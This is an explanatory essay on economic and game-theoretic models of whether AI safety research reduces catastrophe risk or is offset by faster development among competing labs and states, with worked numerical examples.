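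With step risk, each advance carries its own danger whatever the pace, so the total risk depends only on how far society goes. Going twice as fast doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years. Jones's first model works this way, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in the 2024 version of their paper. Growing 20 percent a year at a 2 percent annual risk takes society to the same final consumption as growing 10 percent a year at a 1 percent annual risk, with the same total risk but in half the time.

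Speed does harm when rushing makes each advance more dangerous. Suppose a society must cross a stage that takes 50 years at normal speed. Existing technology adds a hazard of 0.4 percent a year, and new advances add 0.1 percent a year at normal speed, rising with the square of the speed. With these invented numbers:

| Speed | Years needed | Yearly hazard | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100 | 0.425% | 0.425 |
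| Normal | 50 | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| Double | 25 | 0.8% | 0.20 |
| Quadruple | 12.5 | 2.0% | 0.25 |

The safest speed here is double the normal one. More generally, when the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, the safest growth rate may be finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero, according to a passage of the 2025 paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). 2PM, a business newsletter, goes too far in concluding that slowing down is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". In the paper's 2024 version, the effect of speed on step risk is ambiguous, and a complete halt is the safest path when all the danger comes from new advances.

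The second half of the case concerns wealth. In the 2024 model, potential output grows steadily and society decides how much of it to give up for safety. At first it gives up nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they give up enough output to bring the hazard down. The hazard therefore follows an upside-down U, which economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period start sooner, and the prospect of a richer future also makes people more careful now.

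This depends on risk aversion, as Jones's result does. If risk aversion is above 1, the hazard falls quickly enough for long-run survival to be possible. Under log utility, where risk aversion equals 1, the hazard falls too slowly and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Even when all the conditions hold, the benefit can be small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with risk aversion of 1.5 and a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent today. The probability of surviving indefinitely in that world is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

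The hardest condition for an AI safety measure to meet is that everything speeds up together, including the technologies that protect people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective tools improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology can accelerate. Speeding up the dangerous technology can then make a catastrophe certain when society might otherwise have avoided it. A safety breakthrough that lets AI companies deploy stronger models sooner, while biosecurity and cyber defence advance at their old pace, looks more like this counterexample than like everything speeding up together.

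A slowdown can also reduce risk if researchers use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one AI company that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. Slowing down alone adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, but safety research done in those months makes every later model less dangerous. The full-speed scenario uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the company first devotes all its computing power to safety and then follows its original development path up to a year late, the probability falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. These results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

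The other weak point is the assumption of sensible policy. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that fear of losing to a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology at any level of consumption, in which case wealth would not bring safety. A forum *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad reports a different complaint, that the 2020 version treated consumption as the source of danger when technology is the more plausible source. The 2024 model addresses this complaint by making the hazard rise with technology. It doesn't address the objection about rivalry, since a single planner still makes every decision. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they say the result is no argument against regulating risky technologies.

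### Whether safety measures only postpone failure

If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and the only open question is how bad it will be. *AI Safety*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, starts from this assumption. It describes a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. A fall now would break a few bones, but a later fall from higher up may kill her, so a bystander who cares about her should refuse to give her the chalk.

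The argument has four premises. Applied to AI, they are:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

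It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. But the argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous over time, so the second and third premises are false in that case.

This claim is broader than risk compensation. The climber moves at the same pace with or without chalk, and the chalk does harm by keeping her on the rock longer. An AI safety measure could do harm in the same way even if no developer responded to it, as long as AI systems kept growing more powerful.

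*Optimism* is the reply that safety can improve faster than danger grows, which denies the first premise. The three philosophers think this unlikely. Every safeguard relies on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety requires precise control, while even random uses of great power can do damage. And if AI helps defence as much as attack, defence will sometimes fall behind by chance, and the later this happens, the worse the results will be.

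Despite these difficulties, failure isn't certain. Suppose the yearly hazard starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years. It never reaches zero, but the probability that a failure ever happens is only 13 percent. If reliability has a limit, failure is certain eventually, but it may take a very long time. At a constant hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year, the average wait would be 100,000 years, and people would have the benefits of AI throughout.

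*Holism* is the reply that the first failure is the wrong thing to look at. One version holds that a serious failure teaches more than a mild one. Another holds that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final disaster, but the three philosophers call this a speculative gamble. The strongest version uses the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village is obviously right, even though the first attack then falls on the town and is larger.

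The philosophers answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, since destroying the village might prompt precautions that save the town. This shows that the second premise assumes an early accident would stop or redirect AI development, just as a short fall ends the climb of a climber without chalk. Withholding safety measures protects people only if that assumption holds. If companies repair the damage and carry on, people suffer both the early accident and the later catastrophe.

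Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one would kill everyone. A safety measure that prevents the early failure is then worth having if it is more likely to prevent the late failure than the early one would have been, for example if the measure has a 20 percent chance of preventing it and the early failure would have had a 10 percent chance. The first premise sets the measure's chance at zero, so the measure is not worth having if there is any chance that an early failure would prompt people to prevent the late one. The argument depends mostly on that premise. Without it, the conclusion depends on two probabilities that the paper does not estimate.

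The second premise also has a limit when the failure is extinction. If AI is already powerful enough to kill everyone, delaying the failure gives the people alive more years and cannot raise the death toll among them. The philosophers accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only below it, but they doubt that the damage from AI has one, since AI might do worse things to people than kill them.

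*Mitigation* means limiting the damage of a failure instead of preventing it, like a net under the climber. The philosophers don't object to ordinary examples such as developing an antiviral drug, but they doubt that mitigation could contain a final catastrophe, because harm is easier to cause than to undo. They also warn that it may delay failures until systems are more powerful. They concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea on balance, because although the climber would go higher, she could also grab them as she fell. An AI safeguard that works both before and after something goes wrong, such as a reliable way to shut a system down, might resemble the handles more than the chalk.

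The claim that failure is certain is part of a wider dispute about alignment. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to a critic who defends the possibility that powerful AI will share human values and leave humanity alive. They say they have raised "a series of challenges" to this possibility, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Such challenges can justify a high probability of failure, but the original climber argument starts from a probability of 1.

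Commenters on a forum post of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raised similar doubts. One asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. Another, who works on alignment methods, called it an excellent point that also applied to those methods, but noted that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising methods. Withholding safety research would do little to hold such developers back.

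A third reader objected that the paper overlooks pausing or halting development, the main safety measure that some critics of AI want. A pause keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so it doesn't raise the power AI has when it first fails. The third premise is therefore false for a pause, and the argument, if it works at all, supports pausing over measures that help developers continue.

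## Adding rivals who compete to be first

Trammell's developer and Jones's society each decide alone, so they give up only capability when they hold back. A company with rivals can also lose its market to a competitor that holds back less, and a state can likewise lose a military advantage. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued that intense competition pushes AI teams to lower safety standards to move faster. They also found that learning about rivals' progress can make a race more dangerous, although *Information Hazards in AI Races* limits this result to races where even a small lead makes victory much more likely.

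### A contest for a fixed prize

A small contest illustrates what rivalry adds. The example is not a published result, but *Safety and performance with competing managers* uses the same rule for picking the winner.

Suppose n developers compete for a prize worth V, such as control of a market. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of total capability, so a developer at C = 3 with one rival at C = 1 wins three times out of four. Every developer's system adds to the danger. Survival is exp(−X/S), where X is the capability of all the developers added together. Surviving without the prize is worth k, the winner gets V + k, and a catastrophe counts as 0. Each developer therefore maximises

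expected payoff = exp(−X/S) × (V × C/X + k)

As in the case of a lone developer, a small step up in C lowers the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The step also raises the chance of winning, at a rate of (X − C)/X². If all n developers choose the same level, C is X/n and this rate becomes (n − 1)/(nX). Each developer then expects V/n + k if everyone survives. Developers stop where the proportional gain equals the proportional loss:

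[V(n − 1)/(nX)] ÷ (V/n + k) = 1/S, which gives X/S = V(n − 1)/(V + nk)

The left side is the total hazard, and S does not appear on the right. The danger depends on the prize, the number of developers and what they have to lose, but not on how good safety technology is. With V = 2 and k = 1, the formula gives:

| Developers | Total hazard | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 61% |
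| 3 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 22% |

A lone developer wins the prize with the smallest possible step, so in this example all of the danger comes from rivalry.

S drops out of the survival probability because only relative capability decides the winner. When S doubles from 2 to 4, two developers each move from C = 0.5 to C = 1. Their odds of winning stay even, and survival stays at 61 percent. A developer that stayed at 0.5 would fall behind, because its rival could now advance at half the former risk. The offset ratio is exactly 1 for any V, any k and any number of rivals.

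The developers gain nothing from the research either. Each has an expected payoff of 0.61 × 2 = 1.21 both before and after the safety improvement. If they agreed to stop at a negligible capability level, each would get 2. Customers may still gain, since they get stronger AI at the same risk.

This result differs from Trammell's, in which a positive k made safety research backfire. The reason is that the prize here has a fixed size. Suppose instead that winning is worth as much as the winner's own capability. The same steps then give

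X/S = (2n − 1) − n²k/S

With n = 1, this is Trammell's formula. When k is positive, the hazard rises with S for any number of developers, as long as they all find it worthwhile to compete. With k = 1, doubling S from 4 to 8 lowers survival from 14 to 8 percent for two developers and from 47 to 42 percent for a lone developer. A fight over existing customers resembles the fixed prize, while a race to build systems that create new wealth is closer to the growing prize.

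### The safety-performance tradeoff model

The model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe starts from a curve that plots the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company on the curve that gives up some safety ends up with a more capable system if it avoids disaster. Modeling Cooperation compares this with an investor who accepts more risk for a higher return.

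A safety breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance, but competition pushes companies to trade safety for higher performance. In the model, this can cancel the entire safety gain.

It cannot do so once companies reach their capability limit. In the contest with two developers, each chooses C = S/4. If neither can go beyond C = 1, both reach the limit at S = 4, and safety gains start to count after that:

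| Safety level S | Capability of each developer | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 61% |
| 8 | 1 | 78% |
| 16 | 1 | 88% |

Modeling Cooperation's chart of total safety is also flat at first and then rises, so when companies hold back a lot, only a very large improvement is sure to make the outcome safer.

Modeling Cooperation lists three other ways safety research can reduce risk. One is to pursue research that does not scale with performance, which gives rivals no more reason to advance than it gives a lone developer.

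The other two depend on who receives the help. Suppose both developers in the contest start at S = 2, and a better method raises one developer's safety level to 8. That developer moves ahead, and survival changes as follows when the laggard's safety level later catches up:

| Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Survival, no capability limit | Survival, limit of 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
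| 2 | 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 8 | 2 | 65% | 68% |
| 8 | 4 | 62% | 69% |
| 8 | 8 | 61% | 78% |

Helping only one developer raises survival even without a limit, because the other developer then has less chance of winning and adds less total danger than an equal rival would. The offset ratio for this step is about 0.6. Without a limit, sharing the method with the laggard afterward restores an even race and cancels the gain. If the leader is already at its limit, it cannot respond by going further, so sharing raises survival by 10 points.

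This complicates the usual advice to publish safety research as widely as possible. However, these numbers give weak support for favouring the leader without limit, because a fourfold safety advantage raises survival by only 5 points. Favouring the leader also depends on a funder being able to tell who is ahead and on the leader staying there.

Backfire in the tradeoff model depends partly on the rule for deciding who wins. Suppose the odds of winning depend on the gap between the developers' levels instead of the ratio, so that a one-unit lead multiplies a developer's odds by about 2.7 at any level. With V = 2, k = 1 and a limit of 1, neither developer takes any risk when S is below 4, and both go straight to the limit when S is above 4. Survival is 100 percent at S = 3, falls to 67 percent at S = 5 and rises to 78 percent at S = 8.

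In this version, a small lead is worth the same whether both developers are at zero or near the limit, so they have no reason to stop in between. Under the ratio rule, a given lead matters less as total capability grows, so they can stop partway. A funder would need to know which rule better describes real competition, and competition for customers could plausibly follow either. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users change the model's assumptions and compare two scenarios.

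The tradeoff model leaves out the possibility that safety research also helps developers build technologies that raise the capability limit. If safety research does help in this way, Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation even among companies that had reached the limit, but probably less than among companies far below it.

### States that can wait or deploy

Companies in the tradeoff model choose a point on a smooth curve. Stafford and colleagues instead model two rival states that choose among a few separate options. Each state's knowledge of a technology can rise through three levels, and a state at the third level can deploy without danger. In each round, a state can wait and learn, deploy the most powerful version its knowledge allows or, at the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning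 the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

Each state values a disaster at −1, winning at 0 and losing at −e. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how bad it is to lose to this rival. At e = 0.3, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. Waiting lets a state learn to deploy safely, but it also gives the rival time to win or cause a disaster.

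In the paper's main example, one state has reached the second level and the other is still at the first. Each has a 25 percent chance per round of moving up, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. With enmity at 0.3, the states respond to a safer technology like this:

| Disaster risk per use of the most powerful version | What the states do | Total probability of disaster |
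|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they can | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6% |

Stafford and colleagues put the two changes in behaviour at about 20 and 17 percent. The totals in the last column come from solving their model with the same settings.

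When the risk from the most powerful version is 22 percent, neither state uses it before it is safe, so research that makes it safer reduces a risk that neither state is taking. Once that risk has fallen to 16 percent, both states use this version at every stage, and the total probability of disaster has more than quadrupled. Further safety improvements lower the total, but even when the version's risk is down to 6 percent, the total is higher than when both states waited.

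Higher enmity makes states deploy sooner, so safety gains begin to help at a lower level of safety. By the same calculation, with enmity at 0.6, both states always deploy once the risk of the most powerful version is below about 30 percent, compared with 17 percent at an enmity of 0.3. A programme that cuts this risk from 22 to 10 percent therefore raises the total probability of disaster from 4 to 11 percent when enmity is 0.3, but lowers it from 24 to 11 percent when enmity is 0.6.

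In the model, more enmity either raises the probability of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Safety research looks better among bitter rivals only because they were already taking the risk. A funder who can choose between easing a rivalry and making the rivals' weapons safer should also consider which to do first, since a safety programme that helped while the states were hostile could tempt them to take the risk again if relations improved and they had begun to hold back.

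Stafford and colleagues make two suggestions based on this result. Researchers might sometimes hold back safety findings about powerful weapons until the findings add up to a large improvement. Researchers might also work on making a weaker version of a weapon safer, so that states choose it over the more powerful one. The paper's example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have refrained from fielding partly because they fear mistakes without a human in control. Partial progress on reliability could convince a government that such weapons are safe enough while serious dangers remain.

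The model does not account for how safety researchers build on one another's published work. Holding findings back could therefore delay the large improvement that would make sharing worthwhile.

A close race can be less dangerous than an unequal one, but only when enmity is high and the state that is behind has technology good enough to give it a fair chance of winning. Such a laggard may deploy a technology it barely understands, because it expects to lose if it waits. If it catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely. At lower enmity, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. The title of an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), points to the same pressure on laggards.

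The authors marked this November 2022 draft as preliminary. They prove the sudden jump in risk for states that are level in the race, but rely on numerical calculations when one state leads. They also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous stable pattern of behaviour, so actual rivals could behave more dangerously. The main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when more than two states compete.

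The jumps occur partly because the model includes only a few options. Real states can deploy a system in one region, for one purpose or under close supervision, which would turn some of the jumps into gradual increases. The effect would still go in the same direction, because a state that deploys in small stages can take each stage sooner when the technology becomes safer.

### Splitting resources between speed and safety

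In the contest and in the race between states, safety technology comes from outside. Frontier AI companies also do their own safety work, which uses staff and computing power that could have made them faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model this choice. A firm that puts more of its resources into speed is more likely to reach artificial general intelligence first, but has less left for safety. Putting more into safety lowers the probability of doom but makes artificial general intelligence arrive later.

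Adding firms makes the race more dangerous even if the industry's total resources stay the same, because each firm shifts part of its share from safety to speed. Above the critical number of competitors, firms expect the race to leave them worse off, but they still take part. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it competed, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

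Giving every firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival date of artificial general intelligence. If the number of firms is below the critical number, the extra resources lower the probability of doom once the technology arrives, and if it is above, they raise that probability. With few competitors, firms use part of the extra money or computing power for safety. One explanation is that a firm with a positive stake in the outcome has something to protect. When the expected value is negative, firms compete mainly because their rivals do, and extra resources make the outcome more dangerous.

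Dziuda concludes that governments should not always restrict or tax resources. They could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that firms can pursue both safety and new capability. She and her coauthors also see a role for a publicly supported project that puts safety before speed, because it could lead private competitors to be more cautious.

The effect of cheaper safety is harder to infer from these results. When the price of safety falls, each dollar buys more of it, which gives firms a reason to spend more on safety. A firm can also reach its old safety level for less, which has much the same effect as giving it extra resources. Both effects should favour safety below the critical number, but above it they oppose each other, because firms might use the savings to go faster.

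For example, suppose a firm devotes 30 of its 100 units of resources to safety, and a free tool lets it reach the same safety level with 20. Crowding out occurs if the firm moves all 10 spare units to speed, so its systems arrive sooner but are no safer than they would have been without the tool. If it keeps those units in safety, it gets the tool's full safety benefit.

A funder would therefore want to know whether firms still expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence after accounting for the risk of doom. This is hard to observe because executives have reasons to sound optimistic to investors and worried to regulators. Frontier firms are easier to count, but the critical number of firms depends on the stakes and on how well safety spending works. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the related question of how the price of computing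 power changes what competitors spend on safety.

More bleakly, rivalry might remove restraint altogether. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe hurts every player equally, so the risk has no effect on when they deploy. If AI companies behaved this way, they would already be as reckless as possible and could not respond to better safety technology by taking more risk, so safety research would have its full effect.

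### A partial offset in a race between three labs

A full offset and a backfire both need special conditions, so a more detailed model of the race is useful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research and keeps 5 percent for safety. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

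In the baseline, the labs put half of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. That probability comes from the same AI Futures Project example as in Gan's other paper. Gan then makes safety research more productive, without changing anything else about the technology or the prize:

| Productivity of safety research | Share of computing power for capability research | Risk if the share had stayed at 50% | Risk after labs respond | Offset ratio |
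|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% | 0.34 |
| 2 times | 95% | 32% | 44% | 0.29 |

The labs speed up each time, but this offsets only about a quarter to a third of the safety gain. In the last row, the labs devote only the required minimum of 5 percent of computing power to safety, and the offset ratio falls slightly.

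The odds in this race depend on the gap between arrival dates, much as they did in the version where developers jumped to the limit. But Gan's labs usually choose an intermediate speed because the drawbacks of speed grow as they go faster. At the baseline, one more percentage point of computing power brings arrival forward by only 0.11 months, and each month saved adds more risk than the one before. Going faster also leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

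Rivalry does much more damage here by raising the overall level of risk than by cancelling safety gains. If one rule set the research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, development would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require. Most of the difference arises because a lab that delays could lose the prize to a rival, whereas some lab will win it however slowly they all go. The rest arises because a lab that speeds up alone counts only the danger from its own systems, which is a third of the danger that an industry-wide speed-up would add.

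The common rule doesn't eliminate risk compensation. When safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive, the jointly best research share rises from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

In one of Gan's cases, better safety research slows the race. When safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, the labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research and face an 89 percent probability of catastrophe. When productivity rises to the baseline, they cut that share to 50 percent, and the risk falls to 75 percent. If they had stayed at 95 percent, the risk would have fallen only to 81 percent, so the offset ratio is about −0.8. The labs slow down because a month of delay is worth more when researchers learn more from it.

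These percentages describe a scenario, and the size of the prize effect comes largely from Gan's assumption that racing labs choose a 50 percent research share. The labs in Gan's model also set their research share only once, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed in response to each other.

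## Working out whether safety progress makes rivals race or hold back

Real companies watch each other and can change speed at any time, so one company's restraint may depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two such companies, each caring only about profit, would hold back without a government forcing them to. The question became topical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing frontier AI development to give safety time to catch up.

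In the model, work that speeds up safety progress makes rivals more likely to hold back, while work that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety makes them more likely to race.

### The racing and pacing strategies

One unit of capability is the amount a firm gains in a year of full-speed development. The safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, advances by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face the same hazard, and a disaster permanently ends profits for both.

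Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by a smaller amount, β. If the two firms advance together at full speed, each firm's profit grows by α − β a year.

A firm using the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position relative to its rival and the threshold. If the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance at its pace. If they are slightly past it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far past it, they race. When one firm is ahead, the laggard races to catch up. The leader may keep developing for a while before it waits, or never wait if safety is too far behind.

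### When holding back pays

The comparison is easiest if the hazard is the same, λ a year, at any distance beyond the threshold. Suppose the two firms are level at the threshold, each currently earns a profit of 1 a year, and each discounts the future at a rate r, which is higher than α − β. If both pace forever, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would. The two values are

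pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β)) and racing = 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the growth the firms give up by holding back. With g = 0.5 and joint profit growth of 10 percent a year, holding back lowers growth by 5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of at least 5 percent a year.

Now suppose the hazard is 6 percent and a safety programme cuts it to 4 percent. With a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm. Racing was worth 9.1 years of profit before the programme and 11.1 after it. Two firms that had been pacing without any danger may therefore start to race, with a 33 percent chance of disaster within ten years and eventual disaster if they never stop.

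The offset ratio is undefined here because the programme reduced a risk that neither firm was taking, as happened with the cautious states in the model by Stafford and colleagues. A bigger safety gain would reduce the damage but not eliminate it. Even at a hazard of 1 percent, racing carries a 10 percent chance of disaster per decade, compared with zero under pacing.

### What each firm can expect of the other

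So far the comparison is between two joint outcomes, and neither firm can choose for both. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither firm can gain by changing its own. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs, and the condition just derived gives only the lower one:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
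- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in every situation is not.

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less profit by slowing down if its rival slows down too. If only the leader slows to the pace of safety, it loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If both firms slow down, each gets back (1 − g)β because its rival takes less of its business. Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough to justify slowing down together but not alone.

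A firm between the cutoffs that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, even though both would prefer to pace. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. It earns slightly less than if it had raced from the start, because it gave up its lead for a short period of safety.

With α at 15 percent and β at 5 percent, joint growth is 10 percent, as before. The cutoffs then give:

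| Speed of safety, g | Yearly hazard beyond the threshold | Lower and upper cutoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 5%, 7.5% | Pacing |
| 0.5 | 6% | 5%, 7.5% | Pacing or racing |
| 0.5 | 4% | 5%, 7.5% | Racing |
| 0.7 | 4% | 3%, 4.5% | Pacing or racing |
| 0.8 | 4% | 2%, 3% | Pacing |

The effect of cutting the hazard from 6 to 4 percent therefore depends on whether the firms were already racing. If they were, the ten-year probability of disaster falls from 45 to 33 percent. If they were pacing, it rises from zero to 33 percent. A funder who knows only the hazard can't tell which case applies.

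In the third row ("Racing"), a hazard of 4 percent rules out permanent pacing from a level start, but it guarantees endless racing only if firms also discount the future heavily enough. The discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 25 percent in this example, but with a 15 percent discount rate they add up to only 19 percent. Firms that respond to each other's past behaviour can follow more complicated patterns. Between the cutoffs, firms that are patient enough can even take turns racing and waiting, which gives both a higher payoff than pacing but exposes them to danger.

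Both cutoffs are for firms that count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

### Faster safety and safer overreach

In the last two rows of the table, safety progress encourages restraint. When the threshold moves faster, a pacing firm can grow faster without danger, so it gives up less growth by holding back. If the hazard grows with distance beyond the threshold, safety progress also encourages racing, because racing firms take longer to get far past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first, as long as each extra unit of distance adds no more hazard than the unit before.

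Faster safety progress does not always end racing. When the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance from it, a racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances at almost full speed.

A funder can use this distinction to assess projects. A research programme that keeps producing ways to control each new generation of models makes the threshold advance faster. An emergency shutdown system for models that nobody yet knows how to control reduces the hazard beyond the threshold. Many projects would do some of both. Monitoring tools, for example, might limit the damage from today's uncontrolled models and also help researchers learn how to control the next ones.

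A single breakthrough that moves the threshold forward without changing its speed instead lets two pacing firms at the threshold race until they reach it again. If g is 0.5, a breakthrough worth six months of full-speed development lets them race for a year. Racing during that year is risk compensation, but it adds no danger.

A breakthrough can also lead racing firms to pause. Firms that are level and already past the threshold pause only if the wait for safety to catch up is short enough. With the numbers above and a hazard of 6 percent, the longest wait they accept is about 11 months. If safety needs 18 months to catch up, they race, and the gap grows. A breakthrough that cuts the wait to 6 months makes pausing worthwhile again. At a hazard of 10 percent, they would wait more than three years, so lowering the hazard of overreach also makes firms less willing to wait for safety.

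### When firms can't see each other's progress

Pacing between the cutoffs relies on each firm's threat to race if the other does. The threat is weaker when firms learn about each other's progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the model and it produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that races throughout the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival notices.

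If the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, pacing survives only up to a certain lag. With the same example values, the limits are:

| Yearly hazard beyond the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 5.25% | 1 year |
| 5.5% | 2.2 years |
| 6% | 4.9 years |
| 7.5% or more | Any lag |

A safety gain can therefore end pacing before the hazard reaches the lower cutoff. If rivals cannot see a firm's internal progress for 18 months, firms can pace at a hazard of 6 percent but not at 5.25 percent. A funder that supports this kind of safety measure could protect pacing by also making internal progress visible sooner. The paper suggests that firms could commit to earlier visibility by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research.

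Transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure that firms choose it, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard in this version.

### When the danger comes from advancing

These results concern state risk. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies step risk. In its model, firms that stop can't start again, and the danger ends once both have stopped. The model has no safety threshold, so safety progress can only mean a lower hazard at each level of technology.

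If firms see each other's decisions immediately, the paper finds a ceiling on how far they go. At that point, a firm tied with its rival would gain no more from going further than it would risk. A lower hazard raises the ceiling. If the hazard is the same at every level, lowering it can make the ceiling jump from zero to infinity.

An example with a rising hazard shows how this affects total risk. Suppose going further raises a firm's profits at a rate of 8 percent a year when the two firms are level. The hazard starts at 4 percent a year and grows by 4 percent of itself each year, so it reaches the 8 percent ceiling after about 17 years. If the firms go to the ceiling, the total probability of disaster is 63 percent. Halving the hazard at every level would cut this to 39 percent if the firms still stopped after 17 years. But the firms now take 35 years to reach the ceiling, and going that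 far raises the probability to 78 percent, for an offset ratio of 1.6.

This has the same form as Trammell's result for a single developer. The firms stop at the same yearly hazard as before, but they take longer to reach it. The 78 percent figure depends on the firms reaching the ceiling, which does not always happen in the paper's equilibria, particularly when a small lead captures much of the market.

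Slow information is dangerous here too. Each firm would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If confirmation takes too long, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, even where faster information would have ruled it out.

### The value of a month in a three-lab race

Gan's three labs illustrate how large these effects might be. His measure, the value of a month, is how much cumulative hazard falls when all the labs delay by one more month. A value of 1 percent means a fall of 0.01.

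A lab that delays alone removes only a third of that amount. The delay costs it 0.25 percent in discounting and about 2.5 percent in lost chances of winning the commercial prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, which means a value of about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle. For N labs it is

racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

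where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. A common rule that slows all the labs together counts the whole hazard and leaves their odds unchanged, so its hurdle is only r, or 0.25 percent.

The productivity of safety research doesn't appear in the hurdle and affects the race only by changing the value of a month. More productive research accomplishes more during each month of delay but leaves less danger for the delay to remove, so the value of a month rises at first and later falls as productivity increases from zero. With no safety learning, the value is negative at every speed because waiting only adds months of exposure, and labs would have no reason to slow down.

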